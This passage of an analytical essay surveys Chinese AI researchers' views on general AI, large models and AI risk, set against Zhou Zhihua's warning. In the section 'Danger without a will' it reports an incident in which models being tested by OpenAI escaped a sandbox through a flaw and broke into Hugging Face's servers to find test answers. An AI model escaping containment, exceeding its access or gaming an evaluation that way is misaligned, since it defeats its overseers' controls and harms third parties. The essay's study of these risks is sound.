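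The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) followed in 2020, backed by the city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, where he worked on computer vision. Hannas and colleagues report plans for a staff of a thousand, a "grand unified theory" of intelligence and a "general intelligent agent". Zhu does not mention Zhou in the statements they quote.

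Zhu wants agents that learn big tasks from small amounts of data, whereas most AI systems learn a small task from a great deal of it. A typical system might learn to label a kettle from millions of photographs, while Zhu's agent should be able to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and work out how to make tea. This requires cognition as well as perception, because the agent has to plan, reason about causes and apply what it has learned to new situations.

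*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes how such an agent is supposed to learn. Its designers first give it values, which supply a motive to explore. They then put it in a real environment or a close simulation, an arrangement known as embodiment (具身). The agent acts, observes the results and adjusts. Its values also limit what it learns and does. CSET's analysts expect those values to serve the Communist Party, while Zhu speaks of agents that conform to human emotions, ethics and moral concepts.

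Zhu deliberately gives his agents motives, so his programme is closer to what Zhou fears than the term "general AI" alone would suggest. To answer the danger, Zhu would have to argue that designers can choose those motives and keep them fixed. Liu Yuqing, Huang and their colleagues relied on much the same hope in 2021, though they had doubts.

### Two projects in Wuhan

Wuhan hosts two general-AI projects that use different methods. In May 2021 the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced a Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform to bring AI into the city's industry and research. A computing centre there runs Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles text, images and sound, and by September 2024 the centre was serving about 300 companies. Despite the platform's name, most of this work looks like building useful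 tools, as Zhou recommends.

The second project applies Zhu's ideas. Peking University opened an AI institute in the same zone in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator", a three-dimensional virtual society whose inhabitants interact. Chen Shuo of BIGAI said in March 2025 that it contained millions of people. Officials could use it to try out a policy before imposing it on a real city. Social scientists can rarely run such experiments. Zhu has also suggested using it to monitor population movements.

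Hannas and colleagues think the simulator is also a route to general AI, because agents that help govern a city would learn from it and then govern it better. They show that its developers talk about general AI, but they have much less evidence that the simulator makes any agent more generally intelligent. The uses its developers describe are mostly in planning and public administration. A Chinese news article that Hannas and colleagues cite attributes "emotions, needs, motivations" to the simulated minds, but these may just be variables that make a virtual resident behave plausibly.

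### The CSET figures

CSET's analysts also surveyed Chinese AI researchers in 2020 to measure interest in general AI. Hannas and colleagues report that 74% thought brain-inspired AI would lead to general AI. The figure was 83% among specialists in brain-inspired AI, which is unsurprising because people tend to choose fields they think will succeed. Most of the specialists thought general AI was more than ten years away, while other AI researchers were evenly split between five to ten years and more than ten. These results bear on Zhou's factual claim, but they don't show whether the researchers thought general AI *should* be built. CSET's 2020 study of research in this area found no sign that a breakthrough was imminent.

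The National Natural Science Foundation of China made 69 grants for research joining AI and the brain in 2018, worth $8.1 million, and 49 in 2019, worth $5.6 million. These totals are smaller than talk of a national drive might suggest, but they exclude two unusually large brain-mapping grants, which together came to $13 million, more than either year's total. Local governments also often add money. The totals include other brain-mapping work and brain–computer interfaces, so they do not measure spending on general AI, let alone strong AI.

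Hannas and colleagues also describe about 30 organisations whose work might lead to general AI, among them Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. They define general AI as software that works autonomously in unfamiliar circumstances, whether or not it resembles human intelligence. By that definition, an organisation can pursue general AI without building anything Zhou objected to. Some of the evidence is corporate publicity, such as Tencent's developers calling a game-playing program a "seed" of general AI.

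Funding for general AI therefore does not prove that anyone considered Zhou's argument and rejected it. Officials may never have read the essay, may have taken general AI to mean better tools, or may simply have wanted to keep up with the United States. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the Chinese government funding both large models and brain-inspired alternatives, which looks more like hedging between technical routes than a decision about whether to pursue strong AI.

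The China Computer Federation's record is just as ambiguous. Johnson reports that at the end of 2023 it joined the Anhui provincial government in hosting a national competition for general AI applications, which attracted more than 300 teams. A professional society can publish a member's essay without adopting its advice, and the contest probably rewarded the obedient, useful systems that Zhou wants his colleagues to build.

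## How the question returned with large models

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, almost five years after Zhou's essay. The large models behind such products were an unplanned test of his factual claim. Engineers built them as tools, without copying the brain, and found that a single model could translate, write programs and hold a conversation. If building tools can produce strong AI as a by-product, these models are a likely place for it to appear.

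Chinese scientists also began to discuss extreme risks much more often. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) dates the change to the first half of 2023. BAAI held a full-day forum on the safety of the most advanced models that June, and Andrew Yao (姚期智), a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, spoke about the subject with new urgency.

No one is confirmed to have cited Zhou's essay in the debate over large models, though someone may well have. Huang Tiejun had answered Zhou in 2018, but everyone else's views are best treated as independent of Zhou's essay.

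### Whether large models lead to general AI

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Yin Qi, chairman of the model developer StepFun (阶跃星辰), said the industry stood at the foot of the AGI peak. According to 凤凰网科技's *图灵奖得主重磅发言* (2026), his reason was that models that could once keep at a task for only a few seconds could now work alone for tens of hours. Yin sells such models, but the longer tasks are evidence that progress in tools has not stalled, though this does not show whether the tools have a will. Yao had told the same conference a year earlier that everyone felt AGI was coming faster than they had imagined, according to GMT8 Press' *Yao Qizhi* (2025). Gao Wen, who wrote the 2021 paper on AGI risk with Huang and others, still described AGI as a distant possibility in July 2024.

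People who say general AI is near often mean something other than the machine Zhou warned against. In 中国电子报 (China Electronics News), the engineer Zheng Nanning divides the history of AI into four stages, with today's deep learning as the third. In the fourth, machines would achieve general AI by perceiving and understanding the world as people do, while working from tasks and goals set by people. Zhou could accept most of that, since the goals remain human. The translator of CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, a 2025 interview, notes that Chinese writers who use the term 通用人工智能 usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition.

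Zhu, the director of BIGAI, wants general AI but denies that large models are the way to it. In that interview, from January 2025, he argued that China should not copy the American focus on models that consume enormous amounts of data and computing power. It should try several routes at once, including models of human cognition, new algorithms and learning from small amounts of data. He also made the political argument that the American story of data, computing power and chips as insurmountable barriers discourages investment elsewhere and draws capital to the United States. That April, in a remark Fu quotes, he called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance".

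Zhu returned to the subject at the World AI Conference two days after Yin spoke. In the speech, which the science outlet 知识分子 published as *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026), he argued that intelligence is subjective and comes from within. In his view, a system of values drives an intelligent agent to explore and create, while today's dominant method passively fits a model to outside data. He described much of the talk about AGI as marketing by Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington, and said that a fall in technology shares had confirmed his doubts from 2025.

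The share prices are poor evidence of whether the technology works, because investors can overpay for something that does. Zhu himself compares the boom with the internet bubble of 1999, which burst but left behind the fibre networks and engineers that supported the next two decades of American technology. His argument about values is more serious, but it depends partly on how he defines intelligence. If a model without inner values can do everything Yin describes, Zhu can still refuse to call it intelligent, but that wouldn't help anyone predict what the model will do.

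Zhu's alternative is Tong Tong, an agent in the form of a small girl in a simulated world. He described its progress to the state broadcaster CGTN, in remarks transcribed in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. The agent began in a little room with toys on a table. Its designers then gave it a space to move about in, a three-bedroom flat with a family, a kindergarten and finally a town, where it had to find out who was responsible for a cat. Zhu calls Tong Tong the first AGI agent, and says that most company people who talk about AGI are using the word to raise money. His claim for Tong Tong is generous, because the designers built each of these worlds, and success in them is weak evidence that the agent could cope with one that nobody had prepared.

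Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, spoke in the same session as Yin and made a criticism similar to Zhu's. He said that large models transfer human knowledge to machines and cannot discover knowledge of their own. He added that they lack a reward signal to indicate whether an action was good. He wants machines that learn from their own experience, as a baby does with a toy. His point about rewards is out of date, because developers now commonly train models to reason by rewarding answers that a program can check. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trained its SafeWork-R1 model this way, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers the model's training much like that of other leading models.

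Mei Hong, a software engineer at Peking University and a former president of the CCF, is even more definite than Zhu. In public remarks collected by a Peking University alumni group in *"我们不能主动让位"* (2026), he says that present large models cannot possibly lead to AGI because of the way they work. He argues that a model compresses existing text into a store of knowledge and can combine the pieces in new ways, but without understanding what the combinations mean, so human experts have to check whether the result is knowledge or a hallucination. Mei expects the models' abilities to reach a ceiling within a few years. Still, he thinks they may come to rank with the computer and the internet as milestones in computing.

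Mei's argument from compression proves less than he thinks. A new mathematical proof is also a combination of known steps, and software can check a formal proof without an expert. Huang said in June 2026 that mathematicians at Peking University were already working noticeably faster with AI. If recombination can produce new mathematics, it is unclear which tasks Mei's argument rules out.

Zhu and Mei both support a version of Zhou's factual claim that the mainstream route does not lead to a mind. But their doubts about large models do not commit them to his case against pursuing strong AI. Zhu's agents, with their built-in motives, are closer to what Zhou feared than a large model is.

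### Danger without a will

An incident in July 2026 suggested that a machine might be dangerous even without the intentions of its own that Zhou feared. Zhong Yan (钟言) described it in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on the website of Qiushi (求是), the Communist Party's theory journal. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The researchers had relaxed the safety limits to measure the models' full ability, but had barred them from direct internet access. The models got out through a flaw, inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong compares them to an examinee who climbs out of the exam hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

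Zhong writes that the models acted without malice and were completing a task by removing whatever stood in the way. Zhong adds that checking each statement a model produces would not be enough, because hundreds or thousands of small operations can add up to a route the designers never imagined.

The models were tools by Zhou's classification, yet they crossed a boundary that their makers had set. This is a bigger difficulty for him than any forecast about AGI, because a profession that avoided conscious machines could still have built these models. Zhou could reply that he feared disobedience all along, whatever produces it. But then his warning also applies to mainstream laboratories, and he had reassured the public that most researchers were not pursuing what he warned against.

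Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, raised the problem in a 2022 speech, before ChatGPT was released. He said that people had expected to lose control only when machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks that are hard to steer, not machines that break out of tests, but he too treated control as a separate issue from level of intelligence.

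### Huang from the pause to coexistence

Huang had said in 2018 that nobody could stop the evolution of intelligence, but in 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause in research on only the largest systems. Signing is compatible with his earlier view if he wanted the time for safety work, but a pause was a strange request if he thought that laboratories could not stop at all.

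By mid-2025 Huang preferred faster defences to slower development. When an interviewer asked whether advancing AI's abilities conflicted with safety, he replied that one should not blunt a spear because it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. He did not disown the pause letter, and even credited it with delaying GPT-5. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* rightly calls this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. Elsewhere he called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, but doubted that it would happen. It has not happened at BAAI, which he chairs and which has produced little safety research.

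A shield is a good defense against a criminal who misuses AI, because the defenders can use AI too. It is less clear what a shield against loss of control would be. The defenders would have to contain a system that might be better than they are at finding ways to escape, or rely on other AI systems that they would also have to control.

Huang spoke to reporters at BAAI's annual conference in June 2026. According to the introduction to 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), he called self-improving AI "feasible but not controllable" (可行但不可控), but did not want people to exaggerate the danger. He thought that consciousness in the narrow human sense had not appeared, but that AI already behaved in ways that resembled it. 任 (2026), in *智源黄铁军：人类与AI就是父母与孩子的关系*, reports him saying more plainly that AI is rather like a black box, and that people cannot control it or make sure that it benefits only them.

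Huang hopes that people and AI can coexist rationally. He compares them to parents and children, who quarrel but remain close. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, did not fully agree when they spoke at the conference. He said that people should not be too arrogant, and that early humans had feared fire at least as much as anyone now fears AI. Wang's comparison is only partly reassuring, because an AI might look for ways around human controls, which fire cannot do.

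Huang also observed that AI needs electricity while people need food, but this difference is a weak basis for peace because data centres and farms can compete for land, water and power. Zhao Tingyang's condition of boundless energy was meant to prevent that conflict.

Some of what Huang told the reporters is hard to reconcile with the black box. When asked about robots, he said that developers would never let machines act freely, and that people could monitor everything a robot perceived and intended and stop it before it acted. He may have meant only the robots of the next few years and reserved his pessimism for systems that rewrite themselves, but then the control he promised would fail when people most needed it.

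Huang now accepts more of Zhou's fear than the surviving summary of his 2018 reply suggests, but he still rejects Zhou's advice, probably because he expects enormous benefits. He has described AGI's core mission as guarding and expanding human civilisation, which includes helping people to deal with climate change. Zhou's dilemma rests on the assumption that success would do more harm than good. Huang seems to think the good could outweigh the harm, but he has not explained why it would if nobody is in control.

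### Who would restrict research

Zhang Bo comes closer than Huang to supporting lasting restrictions on research. He believes that intelligence conflicts with control. If people want machines to become intelligent, he says, "we cannot make them completely obey" and must allow them some freedom and initiative. Zhou told the 2022 panel that computer scientists want tools that obey. If Zhang is right, such tools cannot become more intelligent past a certain point unless people accept less obedience.

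Zhang says that machines more intelligent than people would escape control and that people should restrict and regulate them. To prevent accidents, he wants the whole process supervised, from research and development to use. This would constrain researchers, but he does not conclude that they should stop. He has also speculated that fully aligning a large model with human beings would require giving it self-awareness, which he considers unnecessary because machine intelligence need not be the same as human intelligence. He and Zhou are very close on that point. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the risks.

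Yao has backed limits on development too. In October 2023 he and other scientists asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which would redirect research without forbidding any. At a meeting in Beijing the following March he went further and signed a statement recommending red lines for the development of the most advanced AI. Zhang Peng, who runs the large-model company Zhipu, also signed. Shared red lines are at least an attempt to get competitors to hold back together.

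Mei wants limits mainly on use, and his reasons have more to do with engineering than with human survival. In Guiyang in August 2026, he asked whether it was right to hand all work with data to large models. As a counterexample, he gave the online public services that save Chinese citizens from going from one office to another, which work by linking records and don't use a large model. He said that in many specific fields, smaller models built to recognise or classify things do better, and a large model is more than the task needs. He also regards the opacity of large models as their greatest weakness.

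Mei thinks competition over large models has become a contest in "data engineering", which does not suit universities, whose job is to look for basic principles. Like Zhou, he advises colleagues against a line of work, but his reason is wasted talent rather than danger. The alumni group reads his remarks as supporting a stronger principle, that machines may surpass people in perception but that cognition calls for extreme caution. Even if that reading is correct, urging caution is weaker than urging researchers not to pursue the work at all.

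Yin's proposals concern only how AI is used. He expects software agents to have their own identities and credit records, and to find partners and make deals by themselves. He therefore wants rules that establish whom an agent represents and who is responsible for what it does, limit its permissions, and require a record of its actions. These rules are sensible for a machine that does what its owner wants, but they would be less effective against one that finds a way around its permissions.

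Qing Yuan's (青原) essay on AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, published in the Party journal Qiushi in November 2026, contains the most alarming official language of the group. Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan shares this fear with Zhou but does not call for a halt to research. The essay instead proposes safety red lines, laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, along with room for industry to experiment. Zhong had been blunter in July, writing that the answer to the risk was certainly not to refuse to develop or use AI, but to speed up its governance.

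Qing Yuan does not say where the red lines would be, so it is unclear whether they would restrict research, for example by banning the training of systems that can improve themselves, or only the use of finished agents. Qing Yuan also recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, and build trust from there. That is reasonable diplomacy between rivals, but it postpones the hardest subject, and Qing Yuan complains in the same essay that negotiations over a single global standard often take years while the technology keeps moving.

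Competition helps explain why so few of these proposals would stop anything. Sheehan reports that Chinese policy advisers often repeat the phrase "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Zhu told his audience in July 2026 that Washington had made the American company Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models the month before. He took this as proof that countries need their own AI. An official who believes this will want more research despite Zhou's advice.

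### Zhou's work since the essay

Zhou has meanwhile been working on tools that cope with change. Gan Xiao (甘晓) interviewed him about this work for China Science Daily (中国科学报) in August 2026 (*为人工智能打造应对现实世界复杂变化的理论方法体系*). Classical machine learning assumes that future data will resemble the training data. A model trained only on cats and dogs will classify every new animal as one or the other, and a pollution monitor may fail when the climate shifts or a new kind of pollution source appears. Since 2020 a national grant has supported his team's attempt to build models that learn from few examples, follow changing patterns, keep updating and gather information by interacting with their surroundings.

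One of the team's results concerns dynamic regret, a measure of how far a model falls behind in a changing world. Over *T* rounds it is

*R* = Σ *f*ₜ(*x*ₜ) − Σ *f*ₜ(*u*ₜ).

Here *x*ₜ is the model's choice in round *t*, *u*ₜ is a good choice for that round, and *f*ₜ gives the loss, or penalty, for a choice. If *R* grows in proportion to *T*, the average gap *R*/*T* never closes. If *R* grows more slowly, the average gap shrinks towards zero, which is possible only when the world does not change too fast. Gan reports that Zhou's team found an optimal method that avoids the proportional growth.

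The mathematics describes fairly exactly the kind of AI Zhou is willing to build. The model keeps learning and may explore, as Sutton and Zhu also want, but it doesn't choose the losses it tries to reduce. It can become much more adaptable without acquiring an aim of its own. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were also pursuing a task that people had given them, so setting a model's goal does not guarantee control over how the model pursues it.

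Zhou told Gan that no single model can do everything and that the industry has a certain superstition (迷信) about large models. Using a large model where a small one would suffice wastes computing power and can make the result worse. This is an engineering complaint, much like Mei's, and does not bear directly on whether large models could lead to strong AI. His next projects are methods that make AI more trustworthy and "learnware" (学件), his name for a way for many models to work together without revealing their training data.

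He also recalled that when he entered the field in the 1990s, people told him that machine learning was impossible and AI was a fraud. They were wrong, which is some reason to be wary of confident claims that a line of research will fail, including his own about strong AI. He does not discuss strong AI in the interview, and it is unclear whether he has done so since the 2022 panel, so his present view is unknown, as is whether large models have changed his mind about what building tools can produce.
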